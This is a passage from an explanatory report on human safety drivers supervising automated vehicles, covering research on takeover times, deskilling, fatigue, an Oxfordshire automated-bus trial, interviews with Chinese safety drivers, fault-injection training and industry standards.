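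Liang and colleagues report that very early takeover requests bring little further improvement in safety, and that drivers may dismiss them as false alarms. They propose that the vehicle predict how long its particular driver will need and add a buffer. This makes sense if the prediction works, but the slowest responders are probably also the hardest to predict.

The danger can also continue after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars in ordinary traffic. It measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than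 it had been at any point in the previous five.

A light touch on the brake pedal begins the takeover, but the time to collision keeps falling. If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds. It starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the one ahead exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. Here that is 100 divided by 30, or about 3.3 metres per second squared, which is fairly hard braking.

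Drivers tend to take over because a situation is getting worse, so the 78.5 per cent does not mean that they made it worse. The data also cover only takeovers, so they would omit a driver who sat and waited, like those who hit the obstacle on Volvo's track.

Level 3 experiments measure takeover time from the moment the vehicle asks the user to take over. This leaves out the most difficult part for safety drivers, who often have to notice the problem themselves, as Uber expected Vasquez to do. But a safety driver who is watching the road already knows much of what a Level 3 user has to find out after looking up from a film. Average takeover times from these experiments may therefore be too short or too long for safety drivers.

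### Losing a skill and learning the wrong one

Taking over also requires driving skill, which may weaken with disuse. The International Transport Forum distinguishes deskilling, in which workers gradually lose abilities, from mis-skilling, in which they trust an AI system blindly and adopt its biases and errors. After months without braking hard, a deskilled safety driver may do it clumsily. A mis-skilled one may regard a short following distance as normal after months of watching the car follow others too closely. The Forum considers some deskilling acceptable in exchange for AI's benefits but wants authorities to prevent mis-skilling, particularly in safety-critical work.

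This ranking makes sense for supervisors, because someone who is out of practice may still recognise that something is wrong and stop the vehicle, while someone who has adopted the system's errors has no reason to intervene. But losing skill could be just as dangerous for a safety driver who must swerve within two seconds.

Some of the best-known evidence on deskilling comes from aviation. Haslbeck and Zhang (2017), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, asked airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand while an eye tracker recorded how they scanned their instruments. Short-haul pilots, who land often, generally flew better than long-haul pilots, who get few chances to practise. Many long-haul pilots also used scanning patterns that did not suit manual landing. Lack of practice therefore seems to affect where pilots look as well as how they handle the controls, and a supervisor of an automated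 vehicle needs both skills. But the study compared two groups at one time and did not follow the same pilots as they lost practice, so other differences between long-haul and short-haul careers may explain part of the gap.

Railways face a similar change. *D32.4* (2026), a Europe's Rail report on automatic train operation, predicts that Swedish train drivers will become supervisors as trains take over more of the driving, with more exposure to boredom, fatigue, underload and skill degradation. The report identifies these risks through a desk analysis of how tasks would change and does not measure them. There is even less direct evidence of mis-skilling. To test for it among safety drivers, researchers would need to compare the drivers' judgement of gaps, speeds and hazards before and after months of supervising a particular system.

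### Professional operators on real shifts

Few experiments have studied people who supervise automated vehicles for a living. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight safety drivers at a site in Linköping, Sweden, where three small automated buses ran at about 13 kilometres an hour on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a nearby suburb. The safety drivers were experienced bus drivers with four days of extra training, and they looked after the passengers as well as supervising the bus.

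In the first part of the study, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift, and the researchers examined where they looked during complex parts of the route. When a look would have been appropriate, operators failed to look left 21 per cent of the time, right 38 per cent and behind the vehicle 58 per cent. They were generally alert enough, so sleepiness is unlikely to be the main reason for the missed looks.

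The operators may have learned that the shuttle would brake for almost anything near it and stopped checking for themselves. That would be complacency, but it cannot be confirmed from the study, which did not measure how the same people looked around when driving an ordinary bus. They may also have skipped some of those glances there.

The second part of the study followed the site's operators for two months, with wrist-worn sleep trackers and questionnaires before and after each shift. They had slept for less than six hours before 27 per cent of their shifts, yet reached the study's threshold for sleepiness in only 1 per cent. Ahlström and colleagues conclude that insufficient sleep was rare, which is hard to reconcile with the 27 per cent, since they count less than six hours as insufficient. The working conditions may have helped to keep sleepiness rare, because operators could take short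 breaks when they needed them and spent about 40 per cent of their working days driving ordinary buses or trams. That mixture of work might also protect their driving skills, although the study did not test this.

Waymo also treats inattention as a problem for trained safety drivers, whom it calls "autonomous specialists", and uses continued training, countermeasures and regular assessment to address it.

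Supervising several vehicles adds the problem of dividing attention. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operation at road works, had one operator handle simultaneous requests from several vehicles. It treats the number of vehicles one person can manage as an open question, partly because it takes effort to understand a new scene after each switch. A better interface may help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), participants watched automated ground vehicles and aircraft for hazards. They reported better awareness with touch signals, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual signals only, and their workload did not increase.

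In *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, Downes (2025) reports on research at Macquarie University in Australia. Drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and they recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving themselves. Safety drivers may therefore be mistaken when they honestly tell an employer that they feel alert.

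In simulators and on test tracks, researchers can stage the same emergency for every participant without endangering anyone, which no company can do with safety drivers in traffic. These experiments can show whether a type of failure exists and which conditions make it more likely, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it will happen to trained staff. Companies can select and train their safety drivers, and those drivers know that a mistake could kill someone, which should make them more careful than students pressing a button. But they also work for hours at a time, sometimes after a short night, and may watch the same system succeed on the same streets for months. In the Volvo experiments, half an hour of almost faultless driving was enough for some people to rely on the car to handle an obstacle.

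## The working life of a safety operator: an automated bus trial in England

In 2023, six bus drivers from a depot in Slough, west of London, supervised a self-driving electric minibus around Milton Park, a business park in Oxfordshire, and later to the railway station at Didcot. The trial was part of MultiCAV, a project that First Bus, a large British bus company, ran with partners and some government money. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst interviewed all six drivers twice and their trainer once for *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (2024). The researchers work at the University of the West of England, one of the partners. They did not time takeovers or track the drivers' eyes, so their results are much better evidence of how the safety operators experienced the job than of how well they did it.

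### The bus and its routes

The first route, Service 001, was a 12-minute circuit of the business park at up to 20 miles an hour. The bus left every 15 minutes for most of the day and ran for five weeks in February and March. The main road through the park carries about 14,000 vehicles a day, including lorries. Service 002, a 10-kilometre round trip to the station, ran for seven weeks in June and July. The trip took about 40 minutes and included large roundabouts and a stretch where the bus could reach 40 miles an hour. Flower and colleagues report no safety incidents or near misses on either route.

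They class the bus as a prototype Level 4 vehicle because its developer, Fusion Processing, meant it to handle its routes without help. In practice it needed a lot of help. Fusion had not switched on the function for passing stationary vehicles, so the bus stopped behind them, sometimes so close that the operator needed full steering lock to get round. On the first route it could not tell a green traffic light from a red one, so the operator had to override it to keep it moving. It also reacted to overhanging branches that an ordinary bus driver would brush past, so the branches were cut back.

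### Choosing and preparing the operators

First Bus advertised the job on the depot noticeboard. It considered applicants' driving experience, collisions in the previous five years and complaints from the public, and it wanted people with a positive attitude to the trial. The six it chose had driven buses for between four and 16 years.

Researchers at the same university had expected selection to be more complicated. Before the trial, Calvert, Parkin and colleagues (2019), in *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses*, compared what bus and train companies look for in drivers with what research suggests about supervising automation. Much carries over, including spatial awareness, smooth driving, friendliness to passengers, conscientiousness and turning up for shifts. They also identified four requirements with no precedent in ordinary driving:

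- resuming control rapidly in an emergency
- keeping up driving skills that the job rarely uses
- switching confidently between automated and manual driving
- understanding the system well enough to trust it neither too much nor too little.

Resistance to fatigue is on the list of things that carry over, but supervising may cause a different kind of fatigue. Active fatigue comes from continual steering, braking and adjusting, and passive fatigue from watching a system that needs little or no input. In a simulator study that Calvert and colleagues cite, it was passive fatigue that made people worse at braking or steering in an emergency, and half an hour of supervising was enough to change their state. A driver who copes well with a congested high street may not cope with having nothing to do. Calvert and colleagues therefore consider it "very questionable" that the best drivers of ordinary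 buses will also be the best supervisors of automated ones.

Train companies may already require applicants to take a vigilance test, which measures something close to this. The MultiCAV project used no psychological tests, and Flower and colleagues conclude that it did not need any, since First Bus had already selected these drivers and managed their performance. That seems fair for six experienced volunteers on a short trial. But collision and complaint records do not measure any of the four new requirements, so the trial cannot show that a good record as a bus driver predicts good supervision. Flower and colleagues accept that their conclusion may not hold for recruits without bus experience, or for work with long periods of uninterrupted automated driving.

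The MultiCAV operators trained for less than two days, whereas Uber had trained its safety drivers for at least three weeks. The six operators shared one four-hour session on the real route, which gave each of them about 40 minutes, or three circuits. They sat no formal test and were considered ready after two circuits in the driving seat. Unlike Uber's drivers, who worked alone, they had Fusion's staff with them most days during the first service, who could explain what the bus was doing.

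### A shift on the minibus

Each operator usually worked two shifts a week, from 7 am to 6:30 pm with two half-hour breaks. They worked mostly in pairs, with one supervising the bus while the other helped and talked to passengers. They began with two-hour stints in the driving seat, found these intense and cut them to one hour, then went back to two within the first four days. Most said they could do two or three hours, since they drove ordinary buses for four hours at a time. By the summer most, but not all, felt ready to work without a colleague, and the project let them choose.

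The operators were told to take control whenever they were in doubt. They could steer or accelerate, but most often they braked. At first they took over frequently. One operator was frightened by how quickly the bus picked up speed and recalled that "everywhere I was taking control manually". Another took over on the first day when the bus crept forward at a T-junction, and was still nervous at that junction in the summer. Several disliked the bus's position on the road. It went too close to the kerb on some left turns and too wide on others, and its path varied from trip to trip.

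On the first route, three operators reported taking over two to four times a circuit, or once every three to six minutes, not counting roadworks and the places where they always had to drive. On the longer route, one operator said that once or twice a trip the bus met a situation it could not handle.

The operators' reasons for taking over also changed, and by the summer they often did it for the sake of other people. For example, the bus braked harshly near the entrance to an old power station, so one operator regularly drove that part by hand. Operators also took over more when passengers were on board, and in heavy traffic, where a hesitant bus held up the vehicles behind. Experiments that time people's responses would miss this kind of takeover, because the operator knows the route, anticipates the problem and acts before the bus has done anything wrong.

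As they got used to the bus, some operators also began to wait longer before taking over. One would let it drift off course until it started to cross the white line. Another described a trip on which it had "gone up on the kerb" at a roundabout. This operator thought it shouldn't be doing that, but did not take over immediately because the bus usually corrected itself. The drivers in Volvo's test-track experiments had reasoned similarly before they hit the obstacle. A scraped kerb at low speed is a small matter, and waiting may often have been right. But an operator who intervenes too readily in the first week may be waiting too long by the tenth, so a check on trust during selection or training would soon be out of date. Flower and colleagues make a similar point.

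### What they found tiring

None of the six reported boredom or difficulty concentrating, and they said they were less tired than after an ordinary bus shift. Some of their explanations concern the automation, such as not having to steer, but they also mentioned shorter stints, fewer passengers and not handling cash, which are unrelated to it. An ordinary bus shift is also a low standard for comparison, since it can be very tiring. In a survey of 1,353 London bus drivers that Calvert and colleagues cite, 17 per cent had fallen asleep at the wheel in the previous 12 months.

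The stress the operators did report came mainly from their first runs in traffic and, on the public road, from other drivers who followed too closely and did not expect the bus to brake. The operators disagreed about how much they were responsible for. One said "there is no responsibility for the machine", while another rated his contribution to the driving at two out of ten and the system's at eight. The trainer said the operators were legally responsible, as on any bus.

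This account may be too cheerful. The operators were proud of the job and wanted to stay on it, as Flower and colleagues acknowledge. Being alert also does not guarantee looking in the right places, as the shuttle operators in Linköping showed.

Still, the operators may well have been attentive, because they had to take over every few minutes, press buttons at crossings, and swap places with a colleague. Flower and colleagues suggest that the system's limitations may have helped people supervise it better than they would have supervised a perfect one. They also suggest that longer stints may be possible where the work is similarly stimulating. The interviews alone don't establish this, and a bus company that relied on it would have to shorten the stints again once the software needed less help.

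### Compensating for the software: safety drivers in China

The Oxfordshire trial was short, friendly and free of accidents. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 26 people who had done the job for longer and under more pressure. All were current or former safety drivers in China, from eight companies, with between six months and five and a half years in the role. Many had previously driven taxis or worked for ride-hailing platforms. The researchers interviewed them online between March and July 2022, for about an hour each, and sorted their answers into themes. They found participants partly through personal contacts and sought out women and people from different companies, so the proportions below describe only this group.

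Much of the strain came from compensating for faulty software. Every update could change how the car behaved, and the engineers often gave only a rough idea of what was new, so the drivers had to find out the rest in traffic. One driver recalled that an engineer had worked on a car remotely and said it was fixed, but it was not, and the driver almost hit an obstacle while testing it. Even sensible caution in the software added to the drivers' work. A car that slows and stops readily is more likely to be hit from behind, so they had to watch the road behind as well as ahead.

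Companies also disagreed about when drivers should take over. Some wanted them to wait, because an early takeover prevents engineers from seeing what the car would have done, though waiting puts the driver at greater risk. Others told them to act as soon as anything felt wrong. The drivers said they ignored such guidance in an emergency, and 21 of the 26 preferred to take control in risky situations even if the car's decision might be correct. This need not conflict with what happened on Volvo's test track, because the Chinese drivers were talking about danger they had already recognised.

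Twenty-four of the 26 said that supervising took much more attention than driving. Few had noticed their attention fading, and some thought it sharpened over time. One, though, described the work as "very brain-intensive" and was exhausted by evening. They usually drove for no more than an hour at a stretch on busy city streets, which may partly explain why few noticed their attention fading. Chu and colleagues also say that people in a sensitive job might not want to admit lapses.

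The drivers worried about blame as well as injury. Under Chinese traffic law at the time, the safety driver was responsible for the car's violations, even those the software alone had caused. A company could compensate the driver with money but could not restore the points lost from a licence, and a bad record can keep someone out of other driving jobs. Eight participants said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for accidents. Some companies took responsibility if the software was in control, but one driver explained that someone who takes over just before a collision may have helped to cause it, while someone who doesn't has failed to do the job. The drivers insisted that they would take over anyway.

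Such a rule is bad for safety whatever they would do, because it rewards hesitation when quick action is most needed. It may also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes, which those running a test programme need to know about.

Feedback seems to have greatly affected how people felt about the work. One Chinese driver had repeatedly reported a fault at the same junction and felt ignored when it kept happening. On the MultiCAV bus, an operator discovered that pressing the override icons in the wrong order could cause harsh braking, and Fusion corrected the problem. In both countries, drivers learned much of what they knew about the technology by talking to engineers on board. Several of the Chinese drivers hoped to become engineers, but others saw little prospect of advancement. Chu and colleagues titled this part of their findings "I can see the future of AV, but not mine". One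 participant wanted the technology to improve enough to make the job easier without eliminating it.

Other first-hand accounts are scarce. The outsourcing company TaskUs interviewed field operators, who drive vehicles manually when necessary and help passengers at the roadside. *Inside AV safety*, the company's undated summary of that research, lists complaints about long hours of sitting, too few toilets, and long waits that dull attention before a sudden emergency. Many of the operators also enjoyed working outdoors and learning technical skills. A company's summary of its own research is weak evidence, but it describes practical discomforts that are easy to overlook in studies of reaction times.

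### Managing fatigue

The simplest protection is a limit on time in the driving seat. The MultiCAV operators settled on two hours, the Chinese drivers usually did one hour, and Uber required a break after two hours when it resumed testing. In August 2022, Waymo published a much more elaborate programme for its test drivers, with 20 countermeasures for use before, during and after a drive.

It grew partly out of Waymo's experience in 2012 and 2013, when the company was still Google's self-driving car project and let employees try a system that drove on motorways but needed constant supervision. They had two hours of training and knew that cameras were recording them. Some fell asleep anyway, and by the end every participant had shown clear inattention. Waymo found incautious behaviour in 11 per cent of drives shorter than 15 minutes and 66 per cent of those longer than 30 minutes. Although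 these were not professional safety drivers and many of the lapses were deliberate, such as using a phone, the figures suggest that even a one-hour stint is long.

The 2022 programme leaves shift patterns and rest periods to the transport companies that employ the test drivers, and offers them help in planning both. Drivers fill in a short survey when they start or resume supervising, rating their sleepiness over the last five minutes on a nine-point scale. Those who score six (some signs of sleepiness) or higher are prompted to consider an extra break and then fill in the survey again. If the break has not helped, a supervisor can step in.

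A monitoring system in Waymo's test cars looks for signs of fatigue. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022), it can alert the driver with a tone, a vibration under the seat and a flashing light, and send live video to people elsewhere who judge the driver's condition. Waymo also favours giving drivers small tasks in the car, as Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports. This assumes that the problem comes partly from having too little to do, an idea that vigilance researchers dispute.

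All of this depends on tired people being willing to stop. Waymo states that employers should not use the survey to measure performance, which comes close to a right to stop without penalty. But it also recommends that employers reassess drivers who have frequent or severe episodes of fatigue before letting them work alone. There are good safety reasons for that, but a driver who wants solo work might hesitate to choose six on the scale.

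A second person in the car is a limited safeguard against fatigue. Waymo found that the colleague in the passenger seat could not see the driver's face properly and often had other work to do. Test drivers took pride in not looking tired and were reluctant to report people they liked. They timed their extra breaks to suit each other, and some stopped monitoring their own fatigue because they assumed their colleague would notice it. These findings are consistent with the NTSB's view that a colleague would have helped Vasquez, because a television show is much easier to notice from the next seat than drowsiness, and easier to object to.

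Waymo also warns against assuming, as guidance on testing often does, that drivers of nearly finished prototypes need less specialised training than drivers of early ones. Drivers of the later prototypes may need to know less about the system's faults, but they also have less to do, which makes fatigue more likely.

### The rest of a bus driver's job

Bus drivers also look after passengers, and somebody has to do that work when software takes over the driving. Knightley and Avis (2024), of the transport research company TRL, studied this work for the British government in *Automated Passenger Services*. They reviewed the literature, consulted transport operators, accessibility groups and technology companies, and listed 66 non-driving duties of bus, coach and private-hire drivers, 38 of which concern safety or physical access to the vehicle. They then rated how feasible each duty would be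 with nobody from the operator on board.

| Rating | Feasibility without staff on board | Duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Not possible at present | 6 | Helping someone with crutches in and out; preventing overcrowding; checking that passengers are steady before moving off |
| Orange | Difficult | 15 | Dealing with medical emergencies; securing wheelchairs; managing an evacuation |
| Yellow | Possible, but with problems to solve | 21 | Noticing people who want to board; spotting unfastened seat belts; deterring antisocial behaviour |
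| Green | Relatively easy | 24 | Taking fares; deploying ramps; answering general questions |

The colours do not show how much harm would follow if nobody did the job, which Knightley and Avis describe separately. Deploying a ramp is green because automatic ramps exist, but a government interviewee described them as "prone to failure" in practice, and a wheelchair user whose ramp fails may be unable to travel. Nine of the 21 red and orange duties involve recognising that something is wrong, and failure in seven of those nine would put someone's safety at risk.

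The ratings are the research team's own judgement, and those for recognition will probably become outdated sooner than those for physical help. AI cameras may become able to detect when a passenger is unsteady or ill, but Knightley and Avis found no substitute for a person who takes someone's crutches and helps them into a seat. They list noticing the need for such help as a separate duty and rate it green, because the passenger could request help through an app.

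While a safety operator is still on board, these duties take some of their attention away from the road. Flower and colleagues suggest that talking to passengers may help keep an operator alert, but a passenger having a seizure at the back of the bus would need attention at once. The second crew member on the MultiCAV minibus could have gone to help, whereas an operator working alone would first have to stop the bus.

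## Training safety drivers for rare dangers

The operators of the Oxfordshire minibus took over so often that they learned on the job how to get round parked vehicles and through awkward junctions. They had no chance to learn what to do if the steering suddenly pulled towards oncoming traffic, because nothing like that happened. A safety driver might meet such a failure once in a career, so companies that want their drivers to be ready for it have to stage it, usually on a closed track.

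### From the first day to sign-off

Few companies publish how long their training takes. Jalopnik's *Here's What You Have To Do To Get Behind The Wheel* details the programme that Uber described to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2017, when it applied for a test permit. Trainees first shadowed experienced safety drivers. They then spent five days in Pittsburgh, with about 33.5 hours in a car on a closed course and 7.5 in a classroom. From the first day, they faced "error scenarios" in which something went wrong. Anyone who scored too low at the end of the week left the programme. The rest spent another 35 hours on public roads, partly riding along and partly operating the car with an experienced colleague beside them.

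That makes 76 hours, or about two working weeks, although some of the time in the car may have been spent in the passenger seat. Rafaela Vasquez, who trained at Uber later the same year, probably knew how to take over. A course can show that someone is able to take over, but not that they will still be watching the road on their seventy-fourth lap.

MOIA, a Volkswagen company that runs shared rides in Hamburg, puts more emphasis on how trainees watch their surroundings. MOIA's *Change as an Opportunity* describes selecting candidates through an assessment centre, a driving test and a simulator session, then training them in theory, on a test track in Munich and finally in Hamburg traffic. A central part of the theory stage is commentary driving, in which trainees continuously describe what is happening around them. A MOIA trainer says this teaches them to perceive situations consciously,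 whereas ordinary drivers often react by instinct.

Commentary also lets an instructor hear what a trainee has missed, which a gaze-tracking camera cannot detect. It would have helped less with the driver on Volvo's test track who saw the bag but thought the car would steer around it. An instructor would also have to ask trainees what they expect the vehicle to do next.

A company can sign off safety drivers in stages. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, has four types of certificate. According to the *Torc Safety Report* (2024), the lowest allows someone to move a truck with the automated driving system (ADS) switched off. The next allows manual driving with the ADS powered on but not engaged, to collect data. The third covers supervising the ADS on a closed course, and only the highest covers supervising it on public roads. Training includes simulated ADS failures and extreme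 vehicle movements. Qualified safety drivers may not do any other task while the truck is moving, whereas Uber's safety drivers, who worked alone, also had to operate a tablet. At Torc, a second crew member, the "safety conductor", takes notes, monitors the safety driver's performance and can stop the test.

Apple also tested automated cars, and its *Our Approach to Automated Driving System Safety* (2019) explains that trainees drove on public roads under supervision, with a video review afterwards, until they met every performance criterion, however many drives that took. This is harder to schedule than Uber's 35 hours but seems a better rule, since some people need more training than others.

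### Making the car fail on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately making the automation err during training so that the trainee practises noticing and correcting the error. In *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme linked to SAE International, recommends building up to it carefully. Trainees first learn in the classroom what each sensor does and where it is weak. They then see what normal behaviour looks like on a closed course, in scripted scenes with actors where the instructors already know how the vehicle will behave. The instructors wait until after this stage to introduce situations that the automated driving system cannot handle, or to run it in a degraded state, so that the trainee has to recognise the problem and take over.

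The consortium rules out fault-injection evaluations on public roads. It allows simulators for scenarios that could injure someone, but acknowledges that simulators cannot fully reproduce the feel of a moving car.

Apple's 2017 training plan tested safety drivers on some simple faults. Driverless' *Here's How Apple Is Training Their Self-Driving Car Engineers* reports that drivers had to pass seven tests, including sudden steering, acceleration and braking, with two practice runs and three trials for each. The car was controlled electronically, for example with a joystick, so an instructor could produce an error at a chosen moment.

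An exercise with a steering fault at 50 kilometres an hour might go like this:

1. The car drives itself along a straight, empty lane while the trainee watches, with hands on or near the wheel.
2. At a moment the trainee cannot predict, the instructor makes the steering wheel turn about 15 degrees to one side.
3. The trainee notices the pull, grips the wheel and steers back, which switches the automation off.
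4. The car records when the fault began, when the trainee responded and how far the car strayed.
5. The instructor goes through the recording with the trainee and repeats the exercise with a different direction and timing. Some runs contain no fault, so that the trainee does not learn to grab the wheel at every twitch.

At that speed, the turn of the wheel accelerates a typical car sideways at about 1 metre per second squared. Before the trainee responds, the car drifts by half that acceleration multiplied by the square of the response time. The car is still moving sideways when the correction begins, so if the trainee steers back with three times the acceleration of the fault, it drifts another third of that distance before it stops moving outwards. A car two metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres to spare on each side.

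The reaction times in this table come from the 1,143 real takeovers that Liang and colleagues discuss. They are the average for the fastest of the four manufacturers, the overall average and the average for the slowest.

| Reaction time | Drift when the correction begins | Greatest drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 seconds | 0.34 m | 0.46 m | Stays in the lane |
| 1.14 seconds | 0.65 m | 0.87 m | Crosses the line by about 12 cm |
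| 3.10 seconds | 4.8 m | 6.4 m | Crosses the whole of the next lane |

If passing means keeping the car in its lane, the trainee must start correcting the steering within just over one second. The average driver in those takeovers would narrowly fail. The comparison is rough because those takeovers had many causes, and someone already holding the wheel would feel a steering fault quickly. But a trainee on a test track expects a fault, so one who narrowly passes there may react too late on a real road.

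The exercise is much harder at high speed. At 100 kilometres an hour, the same turn of the wheel produces roughly four times the sideways acceleration, and even if the driver responds in 0.83 seconds, the car drifts about 1.4 metres before the correction starts. Practice alone is unlikely to make people fast enough, so the alternative is to restrict what the automation can do. Apple limited the steering, braking and acceleration that its ADS could command, so that its safety drivers could, for example, interrupt a lane change before the car left its lane. It also induced faults at proving grounds to confirm that a safety driver could regain control.

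Fault injection tests the vehicle as well as the trainee. If experienced safety drivers keep failing an exercise, the engineers should probably change the vehicle's software limits before anyone blames the training. Those limits would not help, though, if the steering hardware failed.

Trainees also need to practise with the controls of the vehicle they will supervise. In Apple's 2017 cars, pressing the brake or grabbing the wheel ended electronic control, but pressing the accelerator did not, according to Business Insider. By 2019, pressing the accelerator also gave Apple's safety drivers control. The accelerator's effect matters because people do press it when they take over. OEM Off-Highway's *New Report Analyzes Safety of Humans Reacting to Autonomous Vehicle Failures* describes a simulator study by the Mineta Transportation Institute in which more than three-quarters of drivers accelerated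 and steered after taking over, instead of braking. A third of those drivers believed they had braked. This is a good reason for instructors to show trainees recordings of their practice, since trainees may misremember which pedal they used.

### What a safety driver has to know

Quick reactions are of little use to a safety driver who does not recognise when to take over. Much of that recognition depends on knowing roads and traffic, and the rest on knowing the particular vehicle.

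| Knowledge | A decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Where hazards tend to come from, such as the gap between two parked vans | Where to look next, and whether to slow down before the ADS has detected anything |
| How other road users behave | Whether the driver waiting to merge is likely to pull out |
| Local traffic law | Whether the turn that the ADS has begun is legal here |
| School bus rules | Whether to stop for a bus with flashing red lights on the other side of a divided road |
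| Emergency scenes | Whether to follow a police officer's hand signal when the traffic light shows the opposite |
| How the vehicle handles | How early a loaded lorry must start braking on a wet road |
| The operating limits of the ADS | Whether to take over when light rain becomes a downpour |
| Known weaknesses and recent software changes | Which junctions to approach ready to brake, or to drive by hand |

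Ordinary professional drivers already have most of the knowledge in the first five rows, at least for the places where they usually work, but some of it does not apply in other cities or states. The robotaxi developer Motional (2026) therefore adds teaching on each site's traffic laws and road characteristics to its standard curriculum. It tests manual driving and hazard recognition as well as knowledge of the ADS.

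A training course can easily miss how to approach an emergency scene. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends teaching safety drivers how to deal with police and firefighters after an incident involving the test vehicle. Approaching somebody else's crash is different because the safety driver has to judge within seconds whether the ADS has correctly interpreted a fire hose, a flare or a waving arm.

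Safety drivers need operating limits that are specific enough to act on. Torc Robotics restricts its road tests to particular motorway routes, light or moderate rain, and winds up to force 6 on the Beaufort scale. A driver can check a forecast against these limits. Deciding when moderate rain has become heavy still takes judgement, and the company should tell drivers that nobody will object if they decide early.

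Safety drivers' knowledge of the system's weaknesses goes out of date fastest. The consortium recommends giving them a list of the system's known limitations and recent changes, and going through it with them at least daily. Apple held daily meetings for the same purpose. The Chinese safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed often did not get that much detail. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking, for example, belongs on such a list, because a safety driver who knows about it has a reason to brake without waiting for the car. But the list can only contain what the engineers have noticed, so safety drivers still have to expect failures that are not on it.

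### What the guidance asks for

American standards call safety drivers "in-vehicle fallback test drivers". SAE International first issued J3018, its guidance on testing prototypes, in 2015. That edition said little about the people supervising the prototypes, according to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. This gap drew attention after the Tempe crash. SAE revised J3018 in 2019, and the consortium published its own best practice that November, the same month the NTSB finished its inquiry.

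The current edition of J3018 is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020). It includes material from the consortium's document, and SAE International also reclassified J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice. The British equivalent is PAS 1884, *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (2021), published by BSI, the British national standards body.

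| Document | Date | Scope | Main content on safety drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSC best practice | November 2019 | Level 4 and 5 prototypes on public roads | Selection, classroom and closed-course training, fault injection, supervised road driving, tests, refreshers and daily briefings |
| SAE J3018 | December 2020 | Level 3, 4 and 5 prototypes on public roads | Training of safety drivers, drawing on the AVSC document, and the conduct of road tests |
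| BSI PAS 1884 | November 2021 | Trials of prototypes and of passenger and freight services, on public and private roads | Responsibilities, selection, training, skills tests, refreshers and monitoring by the organisation running the trial |

The documents agree on most of the substance but differ more in scope. J3018 excludes remote test drivers because, according to SAE International, too little was known about that kind of testing to offer even preliminary guidance. PAS 1884 covers working passenger services, which suits British trials like the one at Milton Park. BSI also anticipates vehicles without conventional controls.

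The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium gives its firmest advice on the order of training. Trainees should pass a written exam and show their driving skills before they learn about the automated driving system, then pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before they supervise it on public roads. But the consortium sets no minimum hours or pass marks and lets each company adapt the programme to its own vehicles, so two companies could follow the advice and still produce safety drivers of very different ability.

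Training programmes vary widely. According to TechRadar's *How GM Cruise trains the humans who operate its self-driving cars*, Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, gave its safety drivers a month of training. They practised in a stationary car before rehearsing events such as a flat tyre. The six operators at Milton Park had less than two days of training and no formal test, although BSI had published guidance on testing operators' skills more than a year earlier. Supervising a slow bus on a familiar route may take less training than supervising a car in San Francisco, but nobody has shown how much less, and companies have a financial reason to prefer a low estimate of the training needed.

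Outside examiners might reduce the variation. In July 2026, SAE International issued J3300/3, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, which sets out how certified examiners can test a safety driver's skills. Drivers who pass receive an endorsement to a more general test-driving certificate, and an independent administrator keeps the records. Employers can use the endorsement when they recruit, so it may also help safety drivers change companies. The scheme is voluntary and only a few months old. Its value will depend on whether the exams are hard enough to fail drivers their own employers would have passed.

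Examiners also have to work out how to recognise competence when the car is driving itself. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues asked eight professional driving assessors to think aloud in real traffic jams while sitting in a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, which imitates automation with a hidden human driver. The study concerns Level 3 systems for the public, but examiners of safety drivers face the same difficulty, because a candidate who does nothing for ten minutes may be supervising well or may have stopped paying attention.

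### Whether training improves takeovers

Most experiments on training involve ordinary drivers and vehicles that alert them to take over. Emily Shaw and colleagues at the University of Nottingham developed CHAT, a routine with one of the larger reported effects. The RAC Foundation's *Introducing CHAT (CHeck, Assess and Takeover)* reports that people who had this behavioural training first looked at the road an average of 7.3 seconds after a notification to take over, compared with 21 seconds in the other group. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels more than 350 metres in those extra 13.7 seconds.

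This is a substantial improvement for a Level 3 user who has been watching a film. It is less relevant to a safety driver, who should already be looking at the road. The routine might even need changing for safety drivers. Checking and assessing before taking control is good advice for someone who has half a minute, but a safety driver in the steering exercise has about one second, so they must already have assessed the situation by watching the road.

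*Light Virtual Reality systems for the training of conditionally automated vehicle drivers* (2018) tested people in a high-end driving simulator after they had trained for takeovers. Everyone responded to the takeover requests, including two that gave ten seconds' notice, one for a stationary car in the lane and one for a sensor failure. The result is encouraging for cheap ways to teach a procedure, but because drivers had that notice, it provides little evidence of how they would respond to a sudden fault without a warning.

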